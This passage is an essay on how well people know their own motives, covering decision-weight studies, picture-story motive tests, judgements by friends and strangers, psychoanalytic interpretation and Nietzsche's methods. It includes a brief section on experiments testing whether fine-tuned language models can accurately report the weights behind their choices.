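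Some students may have both wanted to see the film and been glad of the excuse, so that their choice was overdetermined. Similarly, among the students who could easily escape, ten of the 11 who thought Elaine was like them offered to help, as did two of the 11 who thought she was different. This suggests that about two of the ten would have helped even if they had thought she was different, but nobody can tell which two.

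To study one student's motives, it is more practical to have her make many choices between options that differ in several ways at once than to put her through both versions of the film experiment. Two choices provide little evidence, and she might guess the experiment's purpose the second time.

### Estimating one person's weights

A decision weight measures how strongly a feature of the options affects a person's choices, and is estimated from many choices. Suppose a woman looking for a flat says that rent matters more to her than the journey to work. She then makes three choices between flats that differ only in rent and journey to work.

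| Flat she chose | Flat she turned down | What she will pay for a journey one minute shorter |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 a month, 10 minutes from work | £800, 50 minutes | At least £5 a month |
| £1,100, 20 minutes | £800, 40 minutes | At least £15 a month |
| £800, 50 minutes | £1,200, 30 minutes | At most £20 a month |

Her choices imply that she values each minute of travel at £15 to £20 a month. The journeys varied by 40 minutes, so replacing the longest with the shortest was worth £600 to £800 a month to her. The rents varied by only £400. Among these flats, the journey mattered 1.5 to 2 times as much as the rent, so she seems to be wrong about which mattered more.

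But she may have meant the flats she sees advertised every week, and her answer could be true of those even if it was false of the ones in the experiment. If the rents had run from £800 to £2,000, the £1,200 difference would have outweighed the journey, even though her tastes were the same. A fair test has to make clear which options the question is about.

People are also less consistent than this. A researcher usually gives each flat a score by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding up the results. She then assumes that

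probability of choosing flat A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If the scores are equal, the probability that the woman chooses A is 0.5, and if A is ahead by 2, it is about 0.88. A computer then finds the weights that make her actual choices most probable. This method, called logistic regression, allows for her sometimes choosing the worse flat without having changed her mind about what matters.

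The features also have to vary separately. In many cities, cheap flats are far from the centre. If every cheap flat were also far from work, a woman who always chose the cheap one might care a great deal about rent or might like a long commute, and no number of choices would show which. An experimenter can avoid this problem by inventing flats that are both cheap and close to work.

Finally, the researcher asks the woman how much each feature mattered and correlates her answers with the estimated weights. The correlation will be high if she gives high ratings to the features that affected her choices most. The researcher can therefore test whether this particular woman is right about her motives without assuming that her introspection is reliable.

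### Older studies and newer ones

Psychologists call the older form of this method policy capturing, because it aims to capture the rule, or policy, behind someone's judgements. Researchers gave people such as clinicians and stockbrokers a long series of cases to judge, used the judgements to estimate how much weight each person gave each factor, and asked them to state the weights themselves. The stated weights often differed from the estimated ones. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed this research in 1971 and found that people tend to overrate minor factors and underrate how much they rely on a few major ones. A flat-hunter who made this mistake would say she had considered the rent, the journey, the light and the neighbours, when the rent and the journey explained nearly all her choices.

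Some of this apparent ignorance may come from the difficulty of putting weights into numbers. In *The Assessment of Self-Insight in Judgment Policies* (1992), Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty found that many people could recognise the weights estimated from their own judgments when they saw them among other people's. Someone may know roughly how she chooses and still be bad at dividing 100 points among her reasons.

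Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, identify a further problem with the studies of the 1970s and 1980s, which assumed that everyone adds up all the features in proportion to their weights. People often take shortcuts instead. They may choose by a single feature, treat every feature they care about as equally important, or notice only which option is better on each feature and not by how much. If a researcher's model leaves out these shortcuts, it may estimate the wrong weights for someone who uses them, and the researcher may then count that person's accurate report as a mistake.

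Morris and colleagues therefore estimated each person's method of choosing as well as the weight they gave each feature. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, and each option had nine features. In the film study, they later had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. Then they reported how much each feature had mattered and whether they had used each shortcut. Only 40% of them had added up the features as the older studies assumed.

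| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used a single feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who described their method entirely correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Someone guessing at random would have described the method entirely correctly about one time in six. So people knew quite a lot about how they had chosen, though most got some part of the method wrong. The third row matters because about half the people choosing homes relied on one feature, and they only had to name it to get a perfect score.

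When Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, the scientists underestimated how closely reported weights would match estimated weights. They predicted an average correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. Their predictions about choice methods were much more accurate. On average, they expected 36% of people to describe their method correctly.

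### Watching someone else choose

People might report their weights accurately without introspecting. The flat-hunter could remember that she kept choosing the shorter journey and conclude that journey length mattered to her, or assume that she wants what most people want. If so, an observer should be about as accurate as she is, which is what Nisbett and Wilson predicted.

To test this, Morris and colleagues paired each new participant with someone from the first home study or the film study. These observers saw all of that person's choices and had to press the same button she had pressed. They then reported how they thought she had chosen, and were paid more for more accurate reports. The original participants had not been paid for accuracy.

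The observers still did worse. Their average correlation was 0.17 lower for homes (about 0.63) and 0.25 lower for films (about 0.32), and they were less likely to identify the method correctly. Nisbett and Bellows found almost no gap in their study of the applicant to the crisis centre, so the gap here is some of the best evidence that people know things about their own choices that an observer cannot easily work out.

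People could report their weights more accurately than observers do without introspecting. The flat-hunter may remember how much she hated a long commute in her last job, which an observer doesn't know about. Morris and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely to account for the whole gap. If people were relying on memories of past choices, those with more experience of choosing homes or films should have reported their weights more accurately, but they did not. Observers who resembled the chooser in characteristics such as age and race also did no better than other observers. But these tests are indirect, and a person could easily have a theory about herself that has nothing to do with her age or race.

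Individuals' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. Some of this variation is noise, because each person's correlation rests on only nine features. People who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate than the rest. So the flat-hunter's feeling that she understands herself well is very little evidence that her account of her choices is accurate.

The high correlations are compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's finding that shoppers did not notice that position affected their choice, because the two studies asked people about different kinds of influence. Morris and colleagues set out the nine features in a table and asked only about those, so a participant who tended to pick the home on the left would not have had to report it. They also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. The results suggest that people can often rank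 the considerations they have in mind, though they may still miss an influence they were not considering.

People also have little reason to hide from themselves how much they care about kitchens. The flat-hunter would have more reason to if her choices showed that she would pay £100 a month to avoid disabled neighbours. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be motivated to stay ignorant of social biases in their choices, or may know about them and not want to say so. The study's figures are therefore a poor guide to how well the trainee social worker would report a drive to take charge of people.

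### The same test with language models

Researchers studying people have to estimate the weights from choices and can never check the estimate against the truth, but they can train a language model to use weights they have set themselves. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 examples of choices by 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing between flats. Each character's choices followed five randomly generated weights, which never appeared in the training examples. The models' later choices matched these weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. When asked for the weights in separate conversations, the models gave reports that correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Without fine-tuning, the models' answers were almost unrelated to those weights, so common sense about what people like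 does not explain the accuracy.

Training the models on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlations for choices where the researchers had not installed any weights, from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other. But Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. The training that installed the weights may also have installed a tendency to describe them correctly. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) also argue that an accurate report may come from a stored description and not from monitoring the decision. A person who has often heard that she puts rent first could correctly report how much weight she gives it without attending to her choice.

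Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the first part of the experiment on models whose inner workings they could examine. Partway through training, their main model's choices correlated with the installed weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After more training on choices alone, the correlation between reports and choices rose to 0.83. In models that reported accurately, the same parts of the network tended to contribute to both the choices and the reports. This overlap is some evidence that the reports depended on what produced the choices, but it varied too much to be a reliable way to identify accurate models.

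In a rough counterpart to the comparison with observers, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced models' explanations of their answers with explanations by unrelated models that had given the same answers. The models' own explanations were more useful for predicting what they would do next. These experiments on models show that a system can choose consistently by certain weights and be unable to report them, which is harder to establish in a person. They don't show how accurate people are about themselves.

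### Knowing the weight without knowing the drive

Suppose the flat-hunter looks again, and this time she is right that rent matters most to her. She may still not know why. Perhaps she grew up poor and feels safe only when she has savings. Perhaps she wants to be independent of her father, who would otherwise have to help with the rent. Or she may be competing with a sister who bought a house at 30. Any of these motives could give rent the same weight, so she could report the weight accurately and still be wrong about the motive behind it.

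More choices could narrow down the possible motives. If her employer offered to pay the rent directly, a low rent would no longer add to her savings or keep her from being in debt to her father, so she should stop caring about it. If she still chose cheap flats, the researcher would have to look for another explanation, such as a dislike of waste. A lasting drive should also affect choices that have nothing to do with flats. A woman who is competing with her sister might be careful with rent but spend freely on a car that her sister will see. But the researcher has to think of each possible drive before testing for it, and people rarely make enough comparable choices outside a laboratory. Other psychologists use tests to measure lasting motives more directly, without asking people what their motives are.

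A researcher could run a similar experiment with the trainee. She would choose between many pairs of jobs that differed in pay, hours, the number of families they helped, and how much say she would have over her clients' lives. If her choices showed that she gave a lot of weight to having a say, but she reported giving it none, she would be missing something important about herself. But she might report the weight accurately and explain that families in trouble do better when somebody takes charge. The weight alone would not show whether she wanted a say for their sake or her own. To find out, the researcher could include some jobs in which social workers make fewer decisions and the families do better. If the trainee wants a say only because it helps the families, she has no reason to turn those jobs down.

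## Evidence from motive tests, acquaintances and therapy

Few people will take part in a study that examines their motives by having them choose between hundreds of invented jobs. The trainee is more likely to learn about her drive to take charge from a psychological test, a friend or a therapist. All three can give her evidence that does not depend on the accuracy of her introspection. But someone has to interpret that evidence, and that person's own motives may affect the interpretation.

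### Motives in invented stories

In a picture-story test, a person writes a short story about each of several pictures, such as a ship's captain talking to a passenger or two women working in a laboratory. Trained coders then use a manual to count certain kinds of imagery. A character who wants to do a job unusually well adds to the writer's score for achievement. A character who misses an absent friend adds to the writer's score for affiliation, the need for close and friendly relationships. Characters' attempts to control, persuade or impress people add to the score for power. Because the writer never describes herself, she can score highly for a motive she would deny having.

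As Schultheiss and Köllner (2021) explain in *Implicit Motives*, researchers found these categories by arousing a motive in one group of people and looking for imagery that became more common in that group's stories. To study the power motive, David Winter compared stories written after charismatic speeches with stories written after neutral travel reports.

These experiments show that arousing a motive can change what people write. They do not by themselves show that someone who writes this way under ordinary conditions has a strong and lasting motive. The writing could have another cause, just as a face can be red from sunburn rather than running.

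What a score means also depends on the scoring rules. In Winter's system, a character who gives help that nobody asked for adds to the writer's score for power. Suppose the trainee writes that the captain noticed a lost passenger and took him to his cabin. A coder could count this towards power, although the captain seems merely kind. Schultheiss and Köllner define the power motive as a capacity to enjoy having an impact on other people, and the rule makes sense on that definition. But then a high score would suggest only that the trainee enjoys affecting people's lives, not that she wants to run them.

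In *How Do Self-Attributed and Implicit Motives Differ?* (1989), David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger distinguished implicit motives, which such stories are supposed to reveal, from self-attributed motives, which people report on questionnaires. On their theory, implicit motives respond to the pleasure of an activity and influence what a person does spontaneously over long periods. Implicit motives in this sense are very like drives. Self-attributed motives respond more to social expectations and influence deliberate choices in particular situations.

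If people knew their implicit motives, the two kinds of score should be closely related. *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) combined 167 correlations from 56 samples, with a total of 6,151 people. After correction for measurement error, the average correlation was 0.13, so differences in one score account for less than 2% of the differences in the other. For the power motive, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.06 to 0.13, so there may be no relation.

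Newer studies in the analysis tended to find lower correlations than older ones, and by about 2000 the trend was no longer distinguishable from zero. Köllner and Schultheiss suspect that many early researchers wanted to replace the stories with cheaper questionnaires and did not publish studies in which the two disagreed.

Two later studies also found low correlations. Schüler, Brandstätter and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the convergent and discriminant validity of three implicit motive measures*, tested 202 students. Bassler, Dufner and Denissen (2023), in *Motive Perception at First Impressions*, studied 119 people who were finishing university. The table gives the correlation between story scores and questionnaire scores for each motive. Only the figures in the first column are corrected for measurement error.

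| Motive | Köllner and Schultheiss | Schüler and colleagues | Bassler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Affiliation | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Power | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.04 |

Schultheiss and others tested whether questionnaire and story scores disagree only because a questionnaire asks about life in general, while a story responds to a particular picture. They wrote a questionnaire that used the same pictures and asked about the same themes that coders look for in the stories. People's answers to it matched their answers to an ordinary questionnaire but still did not reliably match their stories.

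Story tests and questionnaires about motives both predict behaviour, but often different kinds. Schultheiss and Köllner describe an experiment in which people with high story scores for achievement did better on a test of attention but were no more likely to choose to continue with it. People who described themselves as motivated to achieve were more likely to continue but did no better. In a study of affiliation, story scores predicted friendly gestures such as smiling, while questionnaire scores predicted friendly talk.

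The trainee's application to become a social worker was a deliberate choice, so a questionnaire might predict it better than her stories would. The stories might better predict how she behaves when a client ignores her advice. Schultheiss and Köllner warn that this division is too coarse to hold in every case. Even a perfect test of lasting motives would not show that her drive moved her to apply.

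### A poor test or poor self-knowledge?

A low correlation between stories and questionnaires might show only that the story test is poor. Similarly, random readings from a broken thermometer would not match people's impressions of how warm the kitchen is, but this would be no evidence that people cannot feel the heat.

Story scores are unstable. When people retake the test, their two scores correlate at 0.71 after a day, 0.52 after a month and 0.37 after a year. Köllner and Schultheiss corrected for disagreement between coders, but not for this instability.

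We can estimate how much difference that would make. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. Without any correction for measurement error, Köllner and Schultheiss's average was 0.095. Suppose we use the one-year figure of 0.37 as the reliability of the stories, and 0.78 for the questionnaire, which is how closely people's answers to one affiliation questionnaire matched after 14 months in Bassler and colleagues' study. Then the corrected correlation is

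0.095 / √(0.37 × 0.78) ≈ 0.18.

This assumption is harsh, since some people's motives may really change in a year. The correlation is low even under this assumption, so random error in the scores cannot be the main explanation.

A test can also be consistent and measure the wrong thing. Schüler and colleagues gave the same students three tests of implicit motives: the standard picture-story test, one in which students wrote brief notes about line drawings, and one in which they chose from ready-made statements about drawings. If all three measured the same motives, their scores should agree. Of the nine correlations between different tests of the same motive, only two were statistically significant, at 0.14 and 0.15. The self-report measures agreed better, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.46.

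Part of the trouble comes from the scoring manuals. Schüler and colleagues had coders use the second test's rules to rescore stories that 50 of the students had written for the standard test. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.71 for achievement, 0.38 for affiliation and 0.26 for power. So two careful coders who learned different rules could read the same stories by the trainee and disagree about whether she has a strong power motive.

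Schultheiss and Köllner reply that the other two tests do not yet qualify as implicit motive tests, since nobody has shown that arousing a motive changes people's scores on them. That is a good reason to prefer the standard test. Its scores also predict things such as performance on the attention test, so the stories seem to measure something real that people are bad at reporting. It is less clear that this is what the trainee wants to know when she asks what her motives are, and scores that change so much in a year are a weak basis for telling any one person what drives her.

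### What friends and strangers can see

People who know the trainee may notice things about her that she misses, and sometimes even strangers can. Bassler and colleagues filmed each participant in a casual conversation with the experimenter, usually for only a few minutes. The participants did not know that the conversation was part of the study. Ten strangers watched the films with sound and rated each participant's motives. Their average ratings correlated with participants' self-descriptions at 0.20 for affiliation, 0.30 for achievement and 0.37 for power. The correlations with story scores were lower, at 0.10, 0.20 and −0.02.

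Strangers' ratings may agree with a person's own description without either being right, since she may have told the experimenter about her ambitions while the camera was running. Bassler and colleagues also recorded activity in the muscles used in smiling and frowning while participants looked at pictures such as two children holding hands. Strangers tended to give higher affiliation ratings to people whose faces had responded more warmly to these pictures. The correlation was 0.26, and 0.21 after controlling for the participants' self-descriptions, so the strangers seem to have noticed something the self-descriptions left out. Bassler and colleagues advise against relying on any single correlation, because they examined many and had not preregistered their hypotheses.

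Friends have much more evidence about a person than strangers do. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire asked 165 people to rate their own personalities, and had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them. She compared the ratings with the results of behavioural tests. People were the best judges of their own traits related to neuroticism, such as anxiety. Friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect, and all three groups judged traits related to extraversion about equally well.

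Vazire had predicted this pattern. She reasoned that people judge themselves better than others do on traits that are hard to see from outside, such as anxiety, which a person can feel without showing. Others are better judges of highly desirable or undesirable traits, such as intelligence, because it is hard to be impartial about oneself.

A friend can judge a trait correctly without knowing the motive behind it. Someone may rightly call a man talkative but not know whether he wants company, an audience, or to prevent an awkward silence. Vazire's two considerations also conflict in the trainee's case. A drive to take charge is hard to see from outside, which favours her own judgement, but it is embarrassing, which favours her friends'. She and her friends would probably judge her motives best together. A friend can remind her that she planned every holiday they took and sulked in Lisbon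 when the others changed the route. She can then try to remember what annoyed her about the change.

### The patient's assent

Suppose a psychoanalyst tells a trainee that she wants to take charge of her clients because she once had to take charge of her younger brother. The trainee is silent for a while, then says it must be true. How strongly does her agreement support the psychoanalyst's explanation?

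Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, thought that people resist learning about their unconscious motives. Critics complained that this made his interpretations impossible to refute, because he could count a patient's agreement as confirmation and her disagreement as resistance. In *Constructions in Analysis* (1937), Freud replied that neither answer settles whether an interpretation is correct. He gave little weight to a plain "yes" unless supporting evidence followed, such as new memories that fitted and extended the interpretation. He thought a "no" might mean only that the interpretation was incomplete.

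Freud did not simply take the patient's word for it. But in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984), the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objects that suggestion can produce the new memories as well as the patient's "yes". After months of sessions, the trainee knows what interests her analyst. If she wants his approval, she may search her childhood for episodes about her brother and pass over the rest. Grünbaum cites an observation that patients of rival schools of analysis tend to produce material that supports their own analyst's theory, as we would expect if analysts' expectations influence what patients remember.

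Freud knew about this danger. Grünbaum finds Freud's main answer in lectures from 1917, and calls it the Tally Argument. Its premises are that a neurosis can be lastingly cured only if the patient gains correct insight into its causes, and that only psychoanalysis can give her this insight. If so, a lasting cure shows that the interpretations were correct, because suggestion alone could not have produced it. The argument fails if, as Grünbaum argues, people also recover without treatment or through treatments based on quite different theories.

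People can also accept an interpretation because it would fit almost anyone. For *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test, then handed each of them the same description, presented as an individual result. It included the claim that the student had a great need for other people's liking and admiration. On average, the students rated the description's accuracy at about 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5.

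Forer's students may well have been right that they wanted people to like them, but they would have agreed with the description whoever it was about. If the trainee would accept nine out of ten correct interpretations and eight out of ten false ones, her "yes" should raise the probability that an interpretation is correct from an initial 0.5 to only about 0.53.

The analyst may still be right about the trainee, despite Grünbaum's objection. Moran worries about the patient who accepts that she feels betrayed but cannot endorse the feeling, whereas Grünbaum doubts whether such a patient has learned a fact about herself at all. To find out whether the analyst is right, the trainee needs evidence from a source the analyst did not influence. She could ask her brother what he remembers of those years before telling him what the analyst said.

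### Nietzsche's solitude

Nietzsche tried to avoid other people's influence altogether. *Techniques of Self-Knowledge in Nietzsche and Freud* contrasts Nietzsche's advice to spend time alone with Freud's reliance on a relationship. Nietzsche thought that people who depend on a community avoid conclusions that would separate them from it. He also thought that company keeps people from noticing drives that play no part in social life, and that many people seek it for this reason.

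Solitude would protect the trainee from her analyst's suggestions, but it does not suit her problem very well, because in a mountain hut she would have nobody to take charge of. She might feel peaceful for a fortnight and conclude that she had no such drive, and nobody would be there to mention Lisbon. The paper concludes that people need both solitude and dialogue, which seems right.

Another of Nietzsche's methods relies less on looking inward. In *Schopenhauer as Educator*, he advises a young person to list what she has truly loved so far and look for a pattern. The trainee might list captaining the hockey team, directing the school play and looking after her brother. Each has its own obvious attraction, and she may notice that she was in charge every time only when she sees them together. But she chooses what goes on the list, and she could leave out the two happy years she spent singing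 at the back of a choir.

Nietzsche admired people who had unified many conflicting drives. *Against Focusing on the Internal Conditions of Nietzschean Greatness* (Mollison, 2023) argues that, on Nietzsche's own account of the mind, introspection is too coarse and error-prone to show whether anyone has managed this, so we should look at what the person has accomplished. This makes sense for judging whether someone is great. Accomplishments are less helpful for identifying motives, because a social worker who wants to help and one who wants to be in charge may both have excellent records.

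### Diagnosing other people

Nietzsche was much less cautious about other people's motives. He thought philosophers start from a wish and find arguments for it afterwards, while believing they are pursuing the truth impartially. He called every great philosophy an involuntary memoir. On his account, Kant posited a world beyond all proof to make room for morality, and Spinoza set out his philosophy like geometry because he was timid.

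*A Nietzschean Diagnosis of Philosophers* (Riggs 2016) defends this diagnosis as the best explanation of a widespread pattern of bad reasoning among philosophers. Riggs cites experiments in which Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which philosophers read moral problems affected their judgements, even when they said that they knew the problems and had settled views about them. The finding should make philosophers more modest, but it is not good evidence for Nietzsche's diagnosis. The order of the problems is a cause and not a motive, like the position of the stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, because philosophers have no wish to reach whichever conclusion the order favours. Riggs grants that detailed psychological profiles of individual philosophers would be better evidence, but thinks that collecting them is not feasible.

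In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson argue that nearly everyone misjudges their own motives. Hanson summarises the book in *Mysterious Motivation* as arguing that people are greatly mistaken about their motives in ten areas of life. For example, people think they choose medical treatments mainly to improve their health, but they use medicine more to show that they care about others and to let others show that they care. Hubacher Haerle places Simler and Hanson among the sceptics who think that people name motives largely to manage their reputations.

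Simler and Hanson base part of their case about medicine on an experiment by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. RAND gave some families free medical care and made others pay part of the cost. The families with free care used more of it but were not noticeably healthier on average, although some poorer patients benefited. Simler and Hanson reason that if extra care does so little for health, people must want it for something else.

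However, people may want extra care for the sake of their health and be wrong about how much it helps. A man who takes useless vitamins alone in his bathroom every morning is probably not showing anyone that he cares. A researcher could separate the two explanations by testing whether people lose interest in a treatment once convinced it does not work, and whether they want it more when relatives will know about it. People could also have both motives, like the man who gave to the flood appeal.

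Hanson also points out that people list the features they want in a home and then fall for one that scores badly on them. This surely happens, but the people in Morris and colleagues' experiments reported quite accurately how much weight they gave each feature in their decisions about homes.

### The observer's regress

If every great philosophy is an involuntary memoir, Nietzsche's may be one too. *Techniques of Self-Knowledge in Nietzsche and Freud* mentions the temptation to explain his praise of solitude by his own psychology. Anyone who exposes other people's motives may enjoy feeling shrewder than those people. The critic who points this out may have motives of his own, and so on.

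Like the regress about introspection, this one is a problem only if an observer must verify his own motives before his judgement can count as evidence. A jealous colleague can be right that the trainee is controlling. But if we know he is jealous, we have a specific reason to doubt him that asking him again will not remove.

Adding more observers may not remove the problem either. Suppose the trainee's parents and sister all resent her for leaving a well-paid job in insurance, and all say that she just wants to boss people about. Their agreement adds little, just as her own repeated checks added little, because one motive may have produced all the answers. It is worth even less if they treat her denials as proof, because they would then have reached the same verdict whatever she said or was like.

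Observers with different interests are more useful. Suppose a rival at work likes to think badly of the trainee. There is a 95% chance he would call her controlling if she is, and a 60% chance if she is not. Her best friend is loyal, so the chances are only 50% if she is controlling and 5% if she is not. We start with a probability of 0.5 that she is controlling.

| Who says that she is controlling | Probability that she is |
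|---|---|
| The rival alone | 0.61 |
| The friend alone | 0.91 |
| Both | 0.94 |

Neither the friend nor the rival is impartial. The friend's "yes" is stronger evidence than the rival's because she would rather not say it. For the same reason, the rival's "no" would be stronger evidence than the friend's, lowering the probability to 0.11 rather than about 0.34. The calculation assumes that they formed their opinions independently.

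The same reasoning applies to the researchers who study motive tests. Schultheiss and Köllner work in the tradition that developed the picture-story test, and a low correlation between that test and questionnaires supports the tradition's theory of separate implicit motives. Nicola Baumann, one of Schüler's co-authors, had published research on one of the rival tests. Both teams found that story and questionnaire results barely correlate, which makes it less likely that either team's loyalties explain the finding. They disagree about how much the low correlations between the rival tests matter, and each team has some interest in its own answer to that question.

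Observers with different interests can still all be misled by a flaw in a method they share. A coder who has never met the trainee has no stake in whether she is controlling, and can score her stories without knowing her name. But if ten such coders use a manual that counts unrequested help as a sign of a power motive, they may all give her a high score because the captains in her stories kindly help others without being asked.
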